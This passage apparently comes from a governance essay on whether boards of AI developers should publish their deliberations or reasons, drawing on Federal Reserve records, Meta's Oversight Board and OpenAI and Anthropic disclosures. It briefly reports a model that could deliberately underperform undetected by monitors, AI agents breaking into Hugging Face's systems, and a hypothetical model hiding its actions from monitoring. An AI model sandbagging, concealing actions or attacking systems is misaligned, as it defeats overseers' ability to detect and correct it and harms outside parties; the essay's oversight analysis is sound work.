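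This is direct evidence for the danger that Prat described. But the experiment gave participants their information, so they had no reason to work harder in public, whereas a real director has to decide how much to read. The experiment could therefore detect the harm that publicity does to a discussion, but not the better preparation that seems to have followed publication at the Federal Reserve.

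An earlier version of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports that publicity made committees less likely to abandon the existing arrangement by mistake, a result that matters more for safety boards. If such a mistake would be very harmful, the public can be better off with publicity, even though the committee uses its information less well.

Whether publicity helps safety depends on what happens if the board does nothing. Under Anthropic's rules, some risk reports need explicit approval from the board and the trust, so doing nothing delays the model. Publicity might cause some needless delays but prevent a few dangerous releases. At OpenAI, the chief executive ordinarily approves a release and the safety committee can halt it, so doing nothing lets the model go out. In that case, publicity might make the committee too reluctant to intervene. A company that wants its safety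 committee to deliberate in public would be wise to first require the committee's approval for releases.

Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) also tested publicity on real politicians in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*. They worked with a Vietnamese news website to publish profiles of 144 randomly chosen delegates to the National Assembly, including what the delegates had said when questioning ministers. On average, these delegates behaved much like their colleagues. But where many people used the internet, and so more were likely to read the profiles, the profiled delegates took part less and did worse at the next election. *Sunshine works*, Anderson's World Bank comment on the experiment, disputes this negative reading.

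The negative result depends on a subset of delegates, so it is weaker evidence than a clear average effect. But the explanation is plausible. Vietnam's ruling party controls who can stand for election, so a delegate who embarrasses a minister in public may lose the party's support and gain nothing from voters. Publicity gives people a reason to please whoever can punish them, whether or not that is the public.

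Directors of an AI developer can face a choice similar to one that officials face in an authoritarian state, between impressing the public and keeping the support of the colleagues who decide whether they stay. A member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who publicly criticised the chief executive might impress outsiders, but her fellow directors, including the chief executive, are the ones who vote on whether she stays. On a self-perpetuating board, publishing names could therefore make directors more cautious towards their colleagues without making them more accountable to the public.

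### What company boards do in private

Confidentiality does not seem to make ordinary boards argumentative. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of board meetings at companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012) summarises an early version of the study, which covered nine companies, some with a few dozen employees and at least one with over 10,000. The published version covered eleven.

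Management presented only one option on 99% of the issues the board discussed, and directors disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%. But they asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive.

Little recorded disagreement can have innocent causes. A chief executive who expects to lose a vote may drop or change the proposal beforehand, and the person writing the minutes may leave out an argument that ended in agreement. The companies were partly owned by a government, which may have chosen unusual directors or given them unusual concerns. But the study shows that a closed meeting is not enough to produce open disagreement.

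Giving a board only one option may be a bigger problem for safety than the low rate of dissent. If management asks a board to approve a release with extra monitoring, a doubtful director has to oppose the whole plan or let it pass. If the board papers also include a month's delay and a release to a few trusted customers as options, she can support one of those without appearing to attack the chief executive. The study did not test whether more options lead to more disagreement, but a board could try asking for them without changing what it tells the public.

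### Who would be watching?

The Federal Reserve's transcripts have a large expert audience of economists, journalists and investors. Far fewer people outside an AI developer could judge whether its directors had interpreted a safety evaluation correctly, and those people might not have the underlying evidence. This weakens the case for publishing deliberation, because publication makes directors prepare better only if they think someone will notice. It also makes Nguyen's problem worse, since a less expert audience is easier to satisfy with a simple test score.

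If a board published a record of its meetings, competitors, journalists and lawyers would read it closely. Plaintiffs could cite a director's remark about a possible danger years later as proof that the company knew, so her lawyer might advise her to say little, or to raise her doubts by telephone before the meeting. Members can also confer privately before meetings when no record is published. A former Federal Reserve governor quoted by Hansen and colleagues said that Greenspan used to visit other governors in their offices in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If publicity moves the real discussion into private conversations, directors left out of them will know less, and the official record will mislead anyone who relies on it.

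Directors of an AI developer cannot count on secrecy. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had good reason to think that their discussions were private, but they later had to describe them under oath. The realistic alternative to planned publicity is often accidental publicity, at an unpredictable time and in extracts chosen by opposing lawyers. Directors who know this may censor themselves even though the public learns nothing at the time, so the board has the disadvantages of both publicity and secrecy.

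*Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021), a chapter of *Secret Government*, defends private debate among legislators, but only if they are carefully selected and outsiders can hold them to account. Voters can do this at the next election, even if they never hear the debate. AI developers mostly lack an equivalent. Their boards can reasonably argue that privacy helps them think, but boards that choose their own members have the weakest claim to be trusted with it.

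The evidence does not support one rule for everything a board might publish. Most of the harm in these studies came from attaching names to votes or remarks, which led individuals who worried about how they would look to ask fewer questions and dissent less. Elster's argument requires only that a board commit itself to reasons that outsiders can compare across decisions. Nothing in the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that having to explain a decision afterwards would stop directors from questioning each other, although a board that wanted to look united might leave its doubts out of the explanation.

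## Publishing a board's reasons while keeping its discussion private

Appeal court judges debate a case in private, then publish an opinion that explains the result, along with any dissents. A board that controls an AI developer could similarly publish its reasons while keeping its discussion private.

| Format | What the board releases | When | Who checks it | How a board could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
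| Reasoned decision | The result, the evidence and the main reason | Within days or weeks | Readers, who can compare it with later decisions | Give reasons that sound better than the real ones |
| Votes and dissents | The count, with or without names, and the minority's argument | With the decision | Whoever appoints the members | Settle disagreements beforehand, so that every vote is unanimous |
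| Summary minutes | The arguments, usually without names | After a few weeks | The members themselves, who approve the text | Use vague words and leave out awkward points |
| Delayed transcript | Who said what | After five years or more | Researchers and journalists | Hold the real discussion somewhere else |
| Confidential outside review | The full record to one reviewer, and the reviewer's conclusions to everyone | Within months | The reviewer | Choose a friendly reviewer, or keep the findings private |

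Some of these formats work better together. Directors have more reason to write honest minutes if they know that a transcript will eventually become public, and an outside reviewer can compare the published reasons with the discussion behind them.

### Central bank minutes and transcripts

The Federal Reserve publishes records of its interest rate meetings in three stages. On the day of a decision, its committee issues a short statement giving its reasons, how each member voted, and what any dissenters wanted instead. Minutes published three weeks later summarise the arguments without attributing them to individuals, using words such as "a few", "several" and "most" to indicate how many members held a view. The transcript comes out after about five years, with a small amount of confidential material removed.

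A 2008 meeting shows what the last stage, the release of the transcript, adds. On September 16, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee voted unanimously to leave interest rates unchanged. In its statement, it expressed concern about both growth and inflation. The transcript, released in February 2014, showed how much members had still worried about inflation while the financial system was failing. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the meeting and is now one of Anthropic's trustees, later called the decision a mistake. He had left office three weeks before the transcript came out. A transcript released this late can damage members' reputations, but it is unlikely to lead to anyone's removal.

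The Bank of England publishes its minutes at the same time as its decision, with each member's vote, and releases transcripts after eight years. The European Central Bank publishes an account of each meeting about four weeks later. The account leaves out names and individual votes, which helps protect the heads of national central banks from pressure at home.

AI boards would need a delay shorter than five years, since a transcript from five years ago would predate ChatGPT. With a two-year delay, OpenAI would have released its board's November 2023 discussions in November 2025, a month after Ilya Sutskever described many of them under oath. By then most technical details would have been out of date, but some of the people involved would still have been in their jobs.

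Central banks also have an advantage over AI developers because they make decisions on a fixed schedule. The Federal Reserve's committee normally meets eight times a year, so the public knows it has made a decision even when it leaves rates unchanged. When a safety committee chooses not to intervene in a release, the public can't tell that it made a decision. To make these decisions visible, a developer would have to publish a record for every major model, including those its committee did not object to.

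### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In its bylaws, the Oversight Board (2025) describes a process much like an appeal court's. A panel of five members, normally chosen at random, discusses the case in private, and none of them may abstain. The panel drafts a decision with the result, the reasons, any recommendations, and any concurring or dissenting views. The other members then comment on the draft, and a majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel.

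The board does not reveal who sat on a panel, to protect members' safety. It had 21 members when it published its five-year report, so there were more than 20,000 possible panels of five. A company's safety committee cannot give its members this anonymity, because it has only about five and the public knows who they are. If OpenAI announced that one member of its committee had opposed a release, many readers would guess, rightly or wrongly, that it was Paul Christiano.

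The Oversight Board's September 2026 decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, is a good example of the format. Someone posted an apparently AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor making an offensive remark about refugees and rape. A majority found that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, and ordered Meta to remove it. A minority thought the video was aimed at the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. Members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. The majority would have added a "High Risk" label, one minority wanted a milder label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation.

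Readers can follow these positions without knowing who held them, and can check whether the board treats the next faked video of a politician the same way. But the decision came about ten months after the video went up in November 2025. Under the bylaws, the board has 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Urgent cases take at most 30 days, without a vote of the whole board. Even 30 days would be slow for an AI developer, which may have to decide on a release within days.

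The board decides very few cases. According to Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*, it published 32 standard decisions, two urgent ones, 19 short summary decisions and one policy opinion in 2024. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its rules on hateful conduct. The board therefore depends on Meta to apply its reasoning to other posts.

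### Does Meta comply?

Meta must obey the Oversight Board's decisions on particular posts, and the board says in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that Meta has done so. Meta does not have to follow the board's broader recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) counted 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025.

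It is harder to tell how many of the Oversight Board's recommendations Meta has carried out. The five-year report says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300. But the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave almost the same figure, 74% of 317, for a broader category that included work in progress and things Meta said it already did. Meta's own figure for 2024, 80% of 292, included recommendations it was only considering.

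The board's public tracker is more useful than any of these totals. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes seven categories for Meta's progress. One is for changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information, another is for changes that Meta reports without publishing the evidence, and another is for recommendations that Meta has "omitted, declined or reframed".

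One recommendation on elections shows why the difference matters. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to develop a framework for judging its efforts to protect elections, and to publish the results. Meta said in June 2025 that it had done so, and the board welcomed this, though it had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked.

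The board also struggles to find out what Meta has not told it. After a whistleblower revealed cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removes them, the board investigated and made 32 recommendations. Meta adopted 26 at least partly, but would not disclose which politicians and businesses the programme covered, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program but won't disclose who is in it*. When Meta mistakenly took action against an Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings in 2026, the board's co-chairs still could not say why cross-check had not covered the account.

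Meta can also change its rules without the board. It relaxed its policies on hateful speech in January 2025, and the board responded in April with criticism and 17 recommendations, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported. Meta funds the board through a trust from which it cannot take money back, but the five-year report describes the board as fully funded only up to 2027. The board had hoped other platforms would submit to similar oversight, but none has.

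The board has shown that a group can publish detailed reasons and dissents for years while keeping its discussions private. But its members mostly judge a company's past decisions about individual posts. Directors who published their reasons for releasing a model would be explaining their own decision, with far more money at stake and possibly before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

### What OpenAI has explained

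OpenAI has given fairly detailed reasons for some safety decisions, but they came from the company, not its board. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had slowed its training. It also described new rules for isolating models from the internet and a monitoring system that used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Staff were expected to pause the model's activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

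Readers can follow most of this reasoning. But OpenAI wrote only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting its largest training run, and did not say how much would be enough. Outsiders therefore cannot judge from the post whether restarting the run ten days later was too soon.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a summary of its safety case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But the overview says that Astra is harder to monitor, and that in some adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

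A reader can therefore reconstruct much of the evidence and infer that OpenAI probably released Astra mainly because it thought its stronger safeguards and Astra's better behaviour outweighed the new dangers. The overview does not list the other options the company considered, such as releasing Astra only to security firms, or the results that would have stopped the release. It also mentions no committee, vote or dissent. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, but readers of the overview cannot tell whether they did.

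The framework offered little help in judging the decision either. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the critical level, and that OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. Instead, OpenAI designated Astra critical before making the update and devised the safeguards as it went along. Reasons are much easier to check against a standard set before the decision.

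OpenAI's safety committee has been more active than its public silence suggests. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence so far that the committee uses its power. But it emerged in a lawsuit about something else, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed, why, or what changed before their release.

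It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber testing three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

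The committee's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has not filled the gap. At the start of October, its front page listed six items from the previous two months. They covered its charitable programmes, recruitment and Christiano's appointment, but not the release of Astra. Christiano's statement on joining is unusually frank about the risks, but it does not discuss that release, which had happened six days earlier. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* said that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an earlier model, but not what they had concluded.

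OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to explain when the committee had required changes or delays, how the committee learned of incidents, and how many staff it had. The group had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to help with oversight. A lack of staff would be a practical obstacle to writing and publishing reasons. Meta's Oversight Board has case managers who take notes and prepare files, whereas OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors.

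### What Anthropic's board and trust have explained

Anthropic's directors and trustees are not publicly known to have explained a vote on any particular release. They may rarely vote on releases, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make those decisions.

Anthropic does give the public reasons for its decisions. When it held back a model with strong cyber abilities, for example, it announced the decision and the main reason. But the public does not know whether the trustees supported the decision, or whether anyone asked them. Anthropic also explains changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy in its own name, although the October 2024 version required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees' short commentary in the company's public benefit report has little room to explain any one decision.

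The most valuable record would cover a release that Anthropic justified mainly by arguing that its rivals' systems already posed similar risks. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve such a case, so each would have a specific decision to explain. The public knows almost nothing about how the trustees judge a model, and even a single page from them would show their reasoning.

### What a board may reasonably withhold

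Boards have good reasons to keep some information out of a published decision. They can redact information that will stay dangerous or private, and delay publishing information that will become harmless.

| Ground | Example | Redact, delay or neither? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A flaw that the model found in hospital software | Delay until engineers have fixed it |
| Dangerous technical detail | The steps by which the model helped a tester to make a toxin | Redact, with no fixed end date |
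| Personnel matters | The name of the evaluator who raised the alarm | Redact the name, but not the concern |
| Trade secrets | A new training method | Redact, or delay until rivals know it |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's advice on who might sue | Redact the advice, but not the facts |
| Embarrassment | The fact that directors saw only one slide of test results | Neither |

A board that saw only one slide before a decision might withhold that fact on security grounds because the slide was about cyberattacks, even though the fact also shows how poorly prepared the board was. The board can remove most of this temptation by stating the ground for each redaction and describing in general terms what is missing. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra when it disclosed the embarrassing fact that the model could sometimes evade its monitors, but withheld how to make the model do it, which could have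 been dangerous to reveal.

Deciding which personnel details to withhold is hardest when the board's decision is about a person. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman because they did not trust him, so redacting his conduct left almost nothing of their reasons. They could have protected Mira Murati by not naming her, but a chief executive has few direct subordinates, and a specific example may still identify who complained. In such a case, the directors could publish what they had verified from documents and show the rest to an outsider.

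Claims of trade secrecy deserve some scepticism too. A company may keep secret a revenue target on which its funding depends, but if fear of missing the target influenced the board, the board should include that in its reasons. The record could say that a delay would have put a major contract at risk, without naming the investor or the sum.

A board needs to wait longer to publish its reasons for halting a model than its reasons for releasing one, because the reasons for a halt could alert thieves and rivals to what an unreleased model can do. The board could announce the halt immediately and give a date by which it will publish the reasons.

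### Showing the full record to an outsider

An outside reviewer with the full record can tell whether a board's published reasons are its real ones, which readers cannot do for themselves. Britain has used this approach for counter-terrorism laws. An independent lawyer with access to secret material reviews how the laws work, and ministers must put the reviewer's reports before Parliament. The public learns what someone outside the government thought of the evidence, most of which it never sees.

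The OpenAI board committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal published only a summary. A better arrangement would let the reviewer publish the conclusions directly, after giving the company a short time to request redactions. It would also fix the reviewer's term and fee in advance, and have someone other than management appoint the reviewer. For OpenAI, the attorneys general could do this. Anthropic's trustees could appoint a reviewer for the board's decisions, but someone else would have to appoint one for the trustees' own decisions.

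A reviewer does not have to review every decision. If a board misrepresents its reasons in three decisions, and each has a one-in-four chance of review, the chance that the reviewer examines at least one of them is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. This could be enough to discourage a board that cares about its reputation, as long as it does not know in advance which decisions the reviewer will pick.

The company could still keep the important conversation out of the record. To make this harder, the reviewer could interview board members separately and ask each one whether the published reasons include their own view. The reviewer may also have to work from the facts the lawyers had, without their opinions, because most American courts do not let a company show privileged legal advice to one outsider and still withhold it from plaintiffs.

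### A one-page record of a release decision

Suppose evaluators ran 20,000 test tasks and found forty cases of a model hiding what it had done. The company's five-member safety committee, which must approve the release, could publish this record on the day the model comes out.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the company release the model to all customers on March 10? |
| Evidence seen | The full evaluation report, all forty transcripts and a report by outside testers. The committee also met the evaluators without their managers. The model hid its actions in 40 of 20,000 tasks (0.2%), and monitoring caught 36 of the 40. |
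| Options | (a) Release to everyone with monitoring; (b) release to 50 business customers for 60 days; (c) delay for 60 days |
| Vote | Four for (b), one for (c) |
| Main reason | At a million tasks a day, a full release would lead to about 200 undetected cases daily. At 10,000 tasks a day, the limited release would lead to about two, and these customers have agreed to check the model's work. |
| Dissent | Forty cases are too few to show that monitoring works. It might really catch only about three-quarters of them. |
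| Conditions | Outside testers will repeat the test every two weeks. The company will withdraw the model within a day if monitoring misses more than a fifth of cases. |
| Withheld | How the monitoring works, until the company replaces it, because the details would help people to evade it; the customers' names, for commercial confidentiality. The outside reviewer has seen both. |
| Review date | May 9 |

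The record contains no names and none of the discussion, but readers can still check the arithmetic and disagree with the conclusion. They can also hold the committee to the standard it applied. If the committee approved another model whose monitoring missed a third of cases in June, people could ask why a fifth had been too many in March.

Leaving out names spares members some of the pressure that made central bankers ask fewer questions in front of an audience, but it also makes each member less accountable. The committee could still give the named votes to whoever appoints its members. This would achieve little at OpenAI, where the Foundation's directors appoint one another, so the outside reviewer should also see the names.

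### Would it become boilerplate?

Companies are good at writing uninformative documents. After a few releases, the lawyers might just copy the last record and change the model's name, so that the main reason is always that the committee "carefully weighed the benefits and risks" and the dissent is always "none".

A record can repeat earlier wording and still be useful. The Federal Reserve's statements often change by only a few words from one meeting to the next, and investors study those changes closely because they know the committee chose them. But AI developers have fewer expert readers, so their boards' records have to include details that are difficult to copy from earlier ones. Test results, rejected options and a condition for withdrawing the model should all differ from one release to the next. A reviewer could also refuse to endorse a record that would fit the previous model equally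 well.

Committees could still choose the numbers that make their decision look good. In the example, "monitoring caught 90% of cases" sounds much better than "200 undetected cases a day", though both describe the same evidence. Requiring dissenters to write their own dissents would help, since they have a reason to mention the less favorable number. If nobody dissents, the committee could ask the evaluators to write the best argument against its decision.

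### Would it invite lawsuits?

A company's lawyers would probably advise against publishing the record. If the model hid a mistake that cost a customer millions of dollars, the customer could point out that the company had expected about two undetected cases a day. The dissent would be especially useful to plaintiffs, so other board members might press the dissenter to withdraw it. Publishing a misleading record could also violate securities law or California's rules on false statements about catastrophic risk.

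Part of this objection is weak, because plaintiffs could often get the same information from the company's files. If stockholders accused directors of ignoring a danger, the directors could also use the record to prove that they had read the evidence, considered alternatives and set conditions.

However, the record would make some lawsuits easier to start, and it would protect the directors better than the company, because an injured customer suing the company does not have to show that the board acted in bad faith. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by restricting how plaintiffs use the record. American law already bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on aviation accidents as evidence in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI should be narrow, because a broad one would let a company keep evidence from the people it harmed by putting that evidence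 in the record. The rule could stop plaintiffs from treating a member's dissent as the company's own admission, while leaving them free to use the test results.
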